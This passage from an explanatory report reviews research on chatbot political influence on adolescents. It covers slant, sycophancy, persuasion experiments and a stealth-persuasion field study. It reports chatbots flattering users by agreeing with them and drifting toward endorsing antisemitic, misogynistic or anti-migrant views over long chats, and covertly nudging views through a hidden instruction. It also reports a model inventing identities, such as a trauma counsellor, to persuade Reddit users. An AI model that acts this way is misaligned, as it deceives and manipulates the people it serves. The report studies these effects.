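The 60% to 90% figure probably overstates what ordinary users would see. The researchers instructed the characters to win the argument, and for one measure of agreement, the AI playing the character decided whether it had won. Many positions were also easy to accept in part. A chatbot can agree with a conservative that people may question official medical claims, and with a liberal that medical professionals should judge vaccine safety, without contradicting itself. The softer answers about illegal voting are better evidence, because the question was the same each time and had one correct answer.

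The two audits are consistent if a chatbot's agreement with users depends on how much of their opinion they express in the conversation. In the Princeton audit, the questions were neutral, and ChatGPT could draw only on old conversations for the user's views. In the Vanderbilt audit, the characters argued their case in every message. A student who asks what a $15 minimum wage would do is closer to the Princeton case, while one who writes that it would obviously ruin her parents' restaurant is closer to the Vanderbilt case.

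### Hateful beliefs over ten exchanges

A chatbot that agrees with whoever is asking does the most harm when the user is drifting towards hatred. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, tested how ten chatbots respond to such users. Six were mainstream general-purpose chatbots, one was Gab's Arya, and three were companions (Replika, Nomi and Character.ai), which offer something like friendship. In 180 conversations of ten exchanges each, analysts posed as users who were curious about antisemitic, misogynistic or anti-migrant ideas, already believed them, or wanted to act on them. They scored every response from 1 (clearly rejected the harmful idea) to 5 (endorsed or assisted harm).

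The nine mainstream systems averaged 1.7, and more than half their responses challenged the user. Their average rose from 1.6 at the first exchange to 2.1 at the tenth, but Claude, which had the lowest average at 1.1, did not get worse as conversations went on. Nomi's average rose by 1.5 points, the most of any system. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* gives an example in which Nomi at first resisted the idea that feminism had harmed men, but after ten exchanges said, "I will no longer defend feminism."

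Companion chatbots averaged 2.0, compared with 1.5 for mainstream general-purpose chatbots. About 6% of the companions' responses (33) scored 4 or higher, compared with 2% (21) of the general-purpose chatbots' responses. Nomi, one of the companions, accepted the user's premise without challenge in nearly half of its responses. These results matter more for teenagers who often socialize with chatbots than for those who only use them for homework. But the sample included only three companions, and the analysts set up their characters to be "edgy" and "judgement-free", which may have encouraged them to agree.

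Arya stood far apart from the other chatbots, with an average of 4.2. About three-quarters of its responses actively encouraged the extremist idea, often by adding conspiracy theories that the analyst hadn't mentioned. Yet in the Washington Post's test, it gave only left-wing arguments in half its answers. The two tests may have used different versions of Arya, but they also asked for different things. A chatbot's answer to a neutral question about taxes is a poor guide to what it will tell a lonely 16-year-old who blames migrants for his problems.

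Dukić and colleagues scored the chatbots' responses but did not measure whether those responses changed anyone's beliefs. The analysts also adapted their follow-up questions to press on any weakness they found, so the scores reflect how the chatbots respond to a determined user more than to a typical one.

### A shift or a split

Slant and sycophancy would change a generation's opinions in different ways. For example, half of a year group might score 40 and half 60 on a scale of opinion on the minimum wage, where 0 is the most left-wing view and 100 the most right-wing. A slanted chatbot that moved everyone 2 points to the left would lower the average from 50 to 48 and leave the two halves 20 points apart. A sycophantic chatbot that moved everyone 2 points further in the direction they already leaned would keep the average at 50 but widen the gap to 24.

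The first change would look like the generational effects that Ghitza and colleagues found for popular presidents, and comparing voters by birth year might reveal it decades later. To detect the second, researchers would have to check whether teenagers' views were further apart or firmer than those of earlier generations at the same age.

Chatbots' slant could shift a whole generation only if most of them leaned the same way, and so far they have. Audits from 2023 to 2026 keep finding a lean to the left, although its size varies a great deal between models and Gemini shows little. For sycophancy to harden divisions, a teenager must already have a view for the chatbot to agree with. Ruth may have none on the minimum wage, in which case she would mostly get the chatbot's default answer.

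If a teenager repeats his parents' opinions to a sycophantic chatbot, it will tend to agree, which would mainly reinforce what he learned at home. This might slow the usual drift away from parents' politics after children leave home. But it is still uncertain whether agreement makes beliefs firmer. In an experiment where a chatbot was instructed to strengthen people's beliefs, their confidence did not rise.

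## How far does one conversation with a chatbot move political opinions?

When researchers instruct a chatbot to argue for one side of a political issue, a text conversation of about ten minutes typically moves adults' opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. Preferences between well-known candidates move much less. Most of the change disappears within months.

### How the experiments work

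Nearly all the experiments follow the same steps. A participant, usually someone paid to complete online surveys, rates her agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns her to a treatment or control group. In the treatment group, she talks to a chatbot instructed in its system prompt to argue for the statement. In the control group, she talks to a chatbot about something unrelated or has no conversation. Everyone rates the statement again straight afterwards, and some researchers contact the participants again weeks or months later.

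The control group is necessary because people's second answers often differ from their first for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, such as having had longer to think. Suppose average agreement rises from 50 to 62 in the treatment group and from 50 to 52 in the control group (invented figures). The effect of the conversation is 10 points, not 12. Researchers usually estimate it with an equation of this kind:

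second rating = a + b × first rating + effect × treated

Here "treated" is 1 for people who had the persuasive conversation and 0 for everyone else, and the researchers estimate a and b from the data. Including the first rating makes the estimate more precise because it accounts for the large differences between people that existed before the experiment.

Even in a study with a control group, participants who have just read ten arguments for a policy can guess which answer the researchers want, and may give it to be helpful. A follow-up months later is a better test, since by then they have little reason to keep pretending.

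### Issues move more than candidates

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems), led three of the main studies. The largest, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), recruited 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 language models. The models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven over nine minutes.

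The average effect across all the chatbot versions tested was 9.4 points. A 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o moved the participants who read it by 6.1 points, while a conversation with GPT-4o moved others by about 9. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but it was a much smaller study.

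Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues studied support for candidates instead of opinions on issues in *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025). According to AIhub, more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump about two months before the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that three rounds of messages moved support by 2 to 3 points out of 100. The chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policies than when they discussed personality, and they had more effect on people who had opposed the candidate than on existing supporters. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

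They also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, where the effects exceeded 10 points. The effects were probably larger there because few American adults had thought much about psychedelics, while nearly all already had a firm opinion of Trump. Chatbots therefore seem to have the most influence on loosely held opinions, which also tend to change again later, as the class of 1965 showed.

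How chatbots compare with ordinary campaigning is less clear. Rand told Scientific American that the effect on candidate preference was substantially larger than one would expect from video or campaign advertisements. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of real political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. But voters often ignore advertisements, while the people in these experiments had agreed to pay attention. Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They showed some of their 5,267 participants a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement and had others discuss the same issue with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive. A year later, Chen, Kalla and Le tested newer models and found that chatbots did outperform advertisements. The newer models are probably more persuasive, but much of the gap between chatbots and real campaigns may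 exist because participants gave the chatbots their full attention.

Participants in the election experiments knew the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas a student who asks for help with homework has no such warning. Knowing this may also have put the participants on their guard and affected the results. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that chatbots persuade less when people think the chatbots are politically biased.

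### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

A 10-point effect would be less remarkable if any well-informed person could achieve it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain discussed one of ten policy issues by text with either a chatbot or a human persuader, without being told which. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the chatbot and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

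| Persuader | Average effect, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Chatbots | About 13 |

No individual human had a higher estimated effect than the chatbots' average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with a chatbot, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of humans.

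The contest suited the chatbots in some ways, since it took place in writing and the participants did not know the people they were talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the chatbots' advantage may not hold against persuaders the audience already knows and trusts. Ruth already knows and trusts her parents and teachers, who can also talk to her face to face for years.

### Many claims, delivered quickly

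The chatbots seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the chatbots' averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the chatbots to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The chatbots then did no better than the coached debaters.

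This limit changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so it doesn't prove that the claims made the difference. Two other results suggest that they did. When the researchers analysed words and claims together, claims were the better predictor of persuasion. The average number of claims also accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across the groups of humans and chatbots.

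It is still unclear why making more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case, without evaluating the claims. This last possibility is the most worrying, because a chatbot could then persuade people without giving them better reasons. An ordinary chatbot answer to a homework question may also present, all at once, a dozen claims that a 15-year-old can't easily check.

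Hackenburg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the 707-issue study, where they instructed chatbots to use eight different strategies. These included telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader listens and draws out the person's experiences. Telling the chatbot to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral appeals and deep canvassing were less effective than that basic instruction. Each additional claim the chatbot made was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

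In Chen, Kalla and Le's benchmark, prompts asking for information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made OpenAI's GPT models substantially less so. In the 707-issue study, by contrast, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were most persuasive with such a prompt. The studies differed in their models, prompts, issues and countries (one took place in the United States, the other in Britain), and any of these differences might explain the disagreement. Telling a chatbot to use more facts evidently doesn't always make it more persuasive, even if the most persuasive conversations tend to contain many facts.

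### Personalization, size and training

Personalization, which many people fear will make chatbots persuasive, added an average of only 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5 in the 707-issue study. The researchers gave some chatbots the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and some versions also used details such as age, gender and party. Argyle and colleagues likewise found no clear gain from tailoring messages to individuals. However, a chatbot could learn much more from years of helping a teenager with homework and personal problems than from nine or ten facts about a stranger, and neither study tested that.

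Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Models given ten times as much computing power in their initial training were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Among the commercial models, which companies had trained further in their own ways, size had no reliable relationship with persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A company could therefore make a chatbot noticeably more persuasive in a routine update, perhaps without intending to.

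Training chatbots to persuade also made them more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. With this method, a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards at the largest companies would not stop someone from building a chatbot like this.

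The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective model, instructions, training and personalization could move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

### Persuasive and less accurate

The same methods tended to make chatbots less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with professionals' ratings, judged 81% of claims in the 707-issue study to be accurate. But when the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate. Vargiu and Nai report that in the election experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning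 ones, although the experimenters had told all of them to be truthful.

The false claims do not seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. A chatbot that has to produce many facts quickly may run out of reliable ones.

Even so, false claims did not make the chatbots less persuasive. In the comparison with debaters, people were almost as likely to feel their partner had lied when the claims were accurate as when they were not. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Rational persuasion, as Akbulut and colleagues define it, has to survive the listener's scrutiny, and these adults could not scrutinise much of what they read. Ruth could look up a figure afterwards, but only if she thought to doubt it.

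### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion matters more if people act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which chatbots encouraged them to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and child poverty. To sign, participants had to enter their names and email addresses. The conversations lasted about seven minutes and raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

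The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A chatbot that could combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause. The increase in signing came mostly from people who did, so chatbots seem able to get sympathisers to act without changing their minds.

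Most persuasion experiments would miss this kind of influence, which could matter for young people. Signing the petition was a small act, but those who signed also agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind it. If a conversation leads a teenager to join a group or go to a meeting, the people she meets there may keep influencing her long after she has forgotten the chatbot's arguments. Friends and husbands seem to have sustained the Bennington women's politics in this way. The petition study did not test for such an effect and reports no later follow-up.

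Donations offer some evidence against lasting effects on behaviour. In the final experiment with human experts, either a canvasser or a chatbot asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The chatbot raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7. When the researchers gave the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the chatbot nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

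### What remains after weeks or months

Follow-ups to single conversations measured different things, but whenever researchers could calculate how much of an opinion change remained, a substantial part had faded.

| Study | What the conversation changed | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* | Confidence in one's own beliefs | Up to 21 days | Confidence still lower |
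| Hackenburg and colleagues, 707 issues | Opinions on British policy | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, as reported by Vargiu and Nai | Preference for Harris or Trump | About a month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues | Opinion on college tuition for undocumented immigrants | Five weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, human experts | Donations to charity | About 4.5 months | None detectable |
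| Hackenburg and colleagues, human experts | Opinions on British policy | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The figure for candidates is the hardest to interpret. A third of a 2- or 3-point effect is at most one point out of 100, so a small measurement error would change the share substantially.

In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, 2,782 participants from the comparison with human experts rated the same issues again, about ten months later for most of them. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. About 3% to 26% of the original effect could therefore have remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Opinions people formed in response to the chatbots' rapid stream of claims did not fade faster than those they formed in slower conversations with humans.

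The researchers had not registered a plan for this follow-up in advance, and about three in ten of the original participants did not take part. But people were as likely to return after talking with a chatbot as after talking with a human. Some of the original effect was still there months later, which is also good evidence that it was not just politeness towards the researchers.

Together, the follow-ups suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. They found that 40% of the effect remained after one month and 14% after ten, which is an average loss of about 11% of the remaining effect per month over the last nine months. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month, only about 0.01% would have been left after ten months. These figures come from different studies, with different models and issues, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

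Suppose a conversation moved Ruth by 13 points, and the effect faded as it did in these adults. By the time she was nearly 16, she would be about 2 points from where she started. If the remaining effect then kept shrinking by 11% a month, less than a tenth of a point would be left when she turned 18. More would remain if the fading continued to slow, but no follow-up has lasted long enough to show whether it does.

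An average change of 1.9 points could mean that everyone moved by about 2 points, or that one person in twenty moved by nearly 40 while the rest returned to their earlier views. The second pattern would fit Kiley and Vaisey's finding that most people return to a settled position and a small minority change for good. It would also matter more politically, because someone who has moved 40 points has probably changed sides. Researchers would need to survey the same people several more times to tell the two patterns apart.

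The drop in confidence in the table suggests that a conversation can also make someone less sure of an opinion without changing it. This may matter little for an adult with settled politics, but for an adolescent whose attitudes are only beginning to settle, repeated doubt might delay that process or make her more willing to consider other views. Three weeks is too short to show whether either happens.

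The longest of these follow-ups lasted ten months, whereas researchers followed the class of 1965 and the Bennington women for decades. The Bennington women were also exposed to the college's influence for years, so even if the effect of one conversation fades within months, that doesn't rule out a lasting effect from hundreds of conversations.

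## Do small influences add up over months of ordinary use?

The most direct evidence comes from the field experiment on universal basic income by Velez and colleagues, in which eight weeks of stealth persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. Years of exposure might have a larger effect, but only if enough of each small change lasts until the next. No study has measured how much lasts in adolescents.

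### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

In June and July 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of these, 4,423 signed up for a chatbot platform the researchers had built. The platform could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations. It ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another chatbot could import a summary of their preferences.

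For the first four weeks, participants did weekly tasks with the chatbot, such as planning a trip, to become familiar with it before the researchers used it to influence anyone. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

| Group | People | Eight weeks of everyday use | Conversation during the final survey |
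|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified chatbot | About autumn |
| Stealth persuasion | 1,422 | Chatbot with a hidden instruction about basic income | About autumn |
| Overt persuasion | 632 | Unmodified chatbot | Argued openly against the person's view of basic income |

The hidden instruction was to argue against basic income with people who supported it and for it with people who opposed it. The chatbot could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. If someone asked how automation might affect her job, for instance, the chatbot could mention basic income and give a reason for or against it. A second model deleted closing paragraphs in which the mention seemed forced.

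By the final survey, the stealth group's views had moved 0.034 SD towards the chatbot's side (margin of error about zero to 0.069). On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, the shift was 1 percentage point (margin of error −1.6 to 3.7). The overt conversation moved views by 0.36 SD, or 21 points.

The models could shift people's views much more than the stealth result suggests. In a separate test before the launch, single conversations about basic income shifted views by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude.

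### How often the subject came up

The researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, and the stealth group had 92,308 conversations in all. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of them. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics, which raised the share to 60% by the end. They estimate that reaching 60% without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

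The chatbot would have had even fewer chances to influence users' views on other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. The war in Iran came up in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. Only about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterm elections, even though they were approaching. At these rates, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss immigration with a chatbot once or twice a year, and abortion about once every five years.

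### Why rarity is not the whole explanation

The figure of 0.034 SD is an average over the whole stealth group, including many people with whom the chatbot never argued. Among those who answered the final survey, the instruction raised the share who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, their average change must have been larger:

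effect on people reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. If rarity alone explained the gap, the two figures would be close.

The seemingly simpler comparison, between people who had encountered basic income and people who had not, could mislead. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) explains that researchers can randomly assign a chatbot's instructions but not the conversation, which the person and the chatbot produce together. In the paper's example, a therapist and an internet troll both talk to a chatbot instructed to be rude. The therapist soon calms it down, while the troll makes it worse. Similarly, people who tell a chatbot about their money worries may already think differently about basic income.

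Dividing by 0.51 avoids this problem, but it assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who never saw the chatbot argue its side. Some of those people saw a hedged mention of basic income. If that moved them a little in the same direction, the true effect on people who did see the chatbot argue its side was below 0.07 SD.

The number of arguments also made no measurable difference. The researchers used conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect on their views was no larger. The groups differed by only about one brief mention per person, though, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of hundreds.

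The arguments may have been too short to persuade. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. The effects of many arguments also had time to fade, since a remark in August could be weeks old by the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the overt conversation's effect immediately. The estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, and 0.09 SD among people who had given it one in the previous week. Rapid fading would produce this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive because people who happened to discuss money just before a survey may differ from others.

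### What users noticed

Even this restrained approach aroused some suspicion. The stealth group was more inclined than the control group to say that the platform felt biased (by 0.12 SD) and was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD). They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend (0.11 SD for each). These effects are small, but each is more than three times the effect on their views of basic income. Their trust in the platform and the number of messages they sent did not measurably change.

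Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could persuade more effectively only by raising politics more often or arguing harder, which would make its attempt easier to detect. Outside auditors could also notice if a chatbot began giving more political answers to the same questions. These are good reasons not to fear a sudden secret campaign, but they are less reassuring about a slant that most chatbots have had from the start, because users would have no unslanted version to compare it with.

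### When someone assigns the topic

Ruth's whole conversation is about the minimum wage, so her homework answer would be more than a passing remark. A closer match is a shorter experiment that the researchers ran on the same platform in July, before the main one. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to argue that social media benefits mental health, without volunteering any harms, or to give both sides roughly equal weight.

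People who got the one-sided version became more favourable to social media by 0.168 SD, about five times the effect of the eight-week stealth campaign. Three weeks later, the effect was 0.101 SD. It was between 0.06 and 0.08 SD in surveys five to eight weeks after the first, and 0.03 SD at nine weeks, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this experiment, and between a third and a half of participants missed each survey.

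The change was mostly in what people thought the evidence showed. They became less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and this effect was still about 0.1 SD after eight weeks. Their support for banning under-16s from social media barely changed at any point. If homework answers work the same way, a slanted answer about the minimum wage might affect what Ruth thinks economists have found for longer than it affects whether she wants to raise it. Whether such beliefs would influence her later opinions is unknown.

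### How small effects could accumulate

Suppose a chatbot pushes a teenager's opinion the same way every month, and some of the accumulated effect survives from each month to the next. The total after n months is then

Eₙ = p + r × Eₙ₋₁

where p is the monthly push and r is the share that survives. If r is less than 1, the total rises towards a ceiling of p / (1 − r), at which each new push only replaces what has faded.

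Suppose an assistant shifts attitudes by 0.02 SD each month. This is close to what the stealth experiment implies, since a total of 0.034 SD after two months requires a monthly shift of 0.026 SD if a third of the accumulated effect survives each month, or 0.017 SD if 95% does. With a shift of 0.02 SD, the effect levels off at 0.02 / (1 − 1/3) = 0.03 SD if a third survives. If 95% survives, it reaches about 0.37 SD after four years, roughly the effect of one overt conversation in the experiment.

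The table adds two possibilities. The first uses the rough pattern from follow-ups of single conversations with adults, in which 40% of the effect remained after one month and each later month retained about 89% of the previous month's effect. In the second, nothing fades, as in Ghitza and colleagues' model of how presidents shape a generation.

| Share of the effect that survives | After two months | After four years | Twelve years after the pushes stop |
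|---|---|---|---|
| One third each month | 0.03 SD | 0.03 SD | None |
| 40% in the first month, then 89% a month | 0.03 SD | 0.09 SD | None |
| 95% each month | 0.04 SD | 0.37 SD | Less than 0.001 SD |
| All of it | 0.04 SD | 0.96 SD | 0.96 SD |

After two months, all four totals are within about 0.013 SD of one another, although after four years the largest is 32 times the smallest. An eight-week experiment with a margin of error of about ±0.035 SD is too imprecise to distinguish them. Velez and colleagues asked about basic income every week and found no sign of growth, with weekly estimates between −0.020 and 0.023 SD. This rules out rapid accumulation, but not slow accumulation that would matter over an adolescence.

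The available measurements in adults suggest that retention is low, as in the first two rows of the table. The 40% in the second row comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up of conversations about British policy. Changes in feelings about political opponents may fade even faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats talked for five minutes with a chatbot about how Republicans think about environmental policy. Their warmth towards Republicans rose by 0.46 SD, but most of the increase was gone a week later.

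The retention rate for adolescents could be lower than for adults, because so much else is changing their views, or higher, because they have fewer settled opinions to return to. It could also depend on repetition. The formula gives every push equal weight, but a tenth argument for the same view might reinforce the first nine or just bore the reader.

A large accumulated effect might still not last. Suppose a girl uses a slanted chatbot from 14 to 18 and then stops. Even if 95% of the effect survives each month, almost none of it is left when she is 30. For the effect to last after she stops, retention would have to rise as she gets older, which is roughly what the impressionable-years hypothesis predicts. If retention rose to 99.5% a month at 18, about 0.18 SD would remain at 30. The effect would also last if she kept using a chatbot with the same slant, but then her use as an adult would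 be sustaining it.

### From these adults to teenagers

The participants in the basic-income experiment averaged 47 years old and were more politically engaged than other registered voters. They had had decades to form views on most issues. The researchers chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it, and they expect smaller effects on issues that divide the parties. But many more issues may be as unfamiliar to a 15-year-old as basic income is to adults.

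Payment and the added news stories gave the chatbot more opportunities to influence participants than it would normally have had. But the instruction was deliberately mild, and nobody had trained the models to be more persuasive. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive information. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the final one but cancelled it because the effect (0.034 SD) was so small, so it is unknown whether any of it lasted.

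The hidden instruction also differed from both slant and sycophancy. It covered a single issue, while a slanted chatbot might lean the same way on wages, taxes, health care and policing. A slight push on each could add up to a general political leaning, even if a teenager rarely asked about the same issue twice. The chatbot in the study always argued against its users, while a sycophantic one would agree with them, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of sycophancy over the same eight weeks.

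### Growing used to a chatbot

A chatbot might also become more influential as people get to know it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 992 adults, who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot had access to earlier conversations. For another, it had access to their answers to a long personal questionnaire, and for a third, it had no personal information.

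In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session, rated it as more competent and became more willing to take its advice. Personalization did not make closeness grow faster, and at first it made people less receptive to advice, perhaps because they found it off-putting that an unfamiliar chatbot seemed to know them. The group whose chatbot had read their questionnaires gradually caught up. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert.

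This suggests that years of ordinary homework help might build trust even if the chatbot remembers nothing about the student. But every participant used a chatbot, so with no comparison group, the ratings might have changed anyway, for example because people had grown used to the questions. Five days is also very short, and willingness to take advice about a strained friendship may not extend to politics.

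Familiarity doesn't always increase attachment. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Croes and Antheunis in which people had seven five-minute conversations with a chatbot over three weeks. Over time, they liked the chatbot less and told it less about themselves. The experiment was in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the novelty may have worn off because the chatbot was not very capable.

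People also stop using chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.ai and reached 439 of them again about a year later. About a quarter of those 439 no longer used chatbots at all. A model that assumes influence accumulates over four unbroken years of use would overstate the effect on people like these, though a student who needs help with homework may have more reason to continue.

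None of these studies measured political attitudes. The closest model for one that could is a month-long experiment, run with OpenAI and reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). It randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot every day about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. A study that replaced one of those topics with current affairs and followed participants for a year or more afterwards could directly estimate how much political influence builds up and how much lasts.

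### Is attention too scarce?

Some researchers doubt that these effects matter much outside experiments. Simon thinks that getting someone's attention is hard, and that changing a view they already hold is even harder. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants have agreed to read long messages from a source they tend to trust.

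Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 midterm elections and found very few. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% replied. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 people for every 100,000 contacted. Foreign influence operations have done no better. In OpenAI's first report on groups that used ChatGPT for propaganda, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

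Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet Democrats did about four points better in key races than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence, because an AI-generated advertisement can't answer a voter's objections and polls can be wrong for many other reasons.

Other writers accept much of this but doubt that it will stay true. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and places current AI between an average person and an average professional persuader. But Linch also suspects that experiments understate what the models can do, because ethical rules forbid the most effective tactics. Researchers from Zurich secretly posted GPT-4o's arguments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the model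 outperformed about 98% of users, partly by inventing identities, including a trauma counsellor. In an earlier OpenAI test without such deception, raters placed its arguments at about the 78th percentile.

*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) argues that models may soon be more persuasive than any human. Those models would still need to get people's attention, which might become easier as chatbot use spreads. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading a voter by chatbot cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting the voter to take part, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. Campaigns could not easily do this on a large scale, but the researchers expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

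The sceptics mostly discuss persuaders who have to find an audience, whereas a homework assistant already has one. Ruth chose to ask it about the minimum wage, and she will read the answer because she has a page to write. Her teacher's assignment gives her a reason to pay attention, much as the researchers' encouragement did for students in Beijing who had ignored foreign news.

But her next assignment will probably be about something else. She may write about immigration in the spring and the Supreme Court a year later. By then, most of any effect on her view of wages would have faded if she is like the adults in these experiments. The separate effects would build on one another only if they all influenced the same broader attitude, such as which party she feels she belongs to. Experiments that measure one policy opinion at a time would not detect that kind of change.

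## Are adolescents easier to influence than adults?

Nobody knows yet, because no randomized experiment seems to have tested whether a chatbot can change the political opinions of people under 18. The available evidence comes from studies of related questions, which give some reason to think that adolescents are easier to influence on subjects they know little about, and some reason to doubt it. Even if adolescents were no easier to persuade than adults, chatbots could still affect the two generations differently.

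### Why the experiment is hard to run

Researchers have run randomized trials of chatbots through schools. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* reports one that assigned 180 Chinese middle-school classes either to usual care or to a chatbot that answered questions about the vaccine. Within two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had had a daughter vaccinated or made an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the usual-care group. But the parents used the chatbot, not the girls, and doctors broadly agree that girls should have the vaccine, while there is no such agreement about what adolescents should think on political questions such as the minimum wage.

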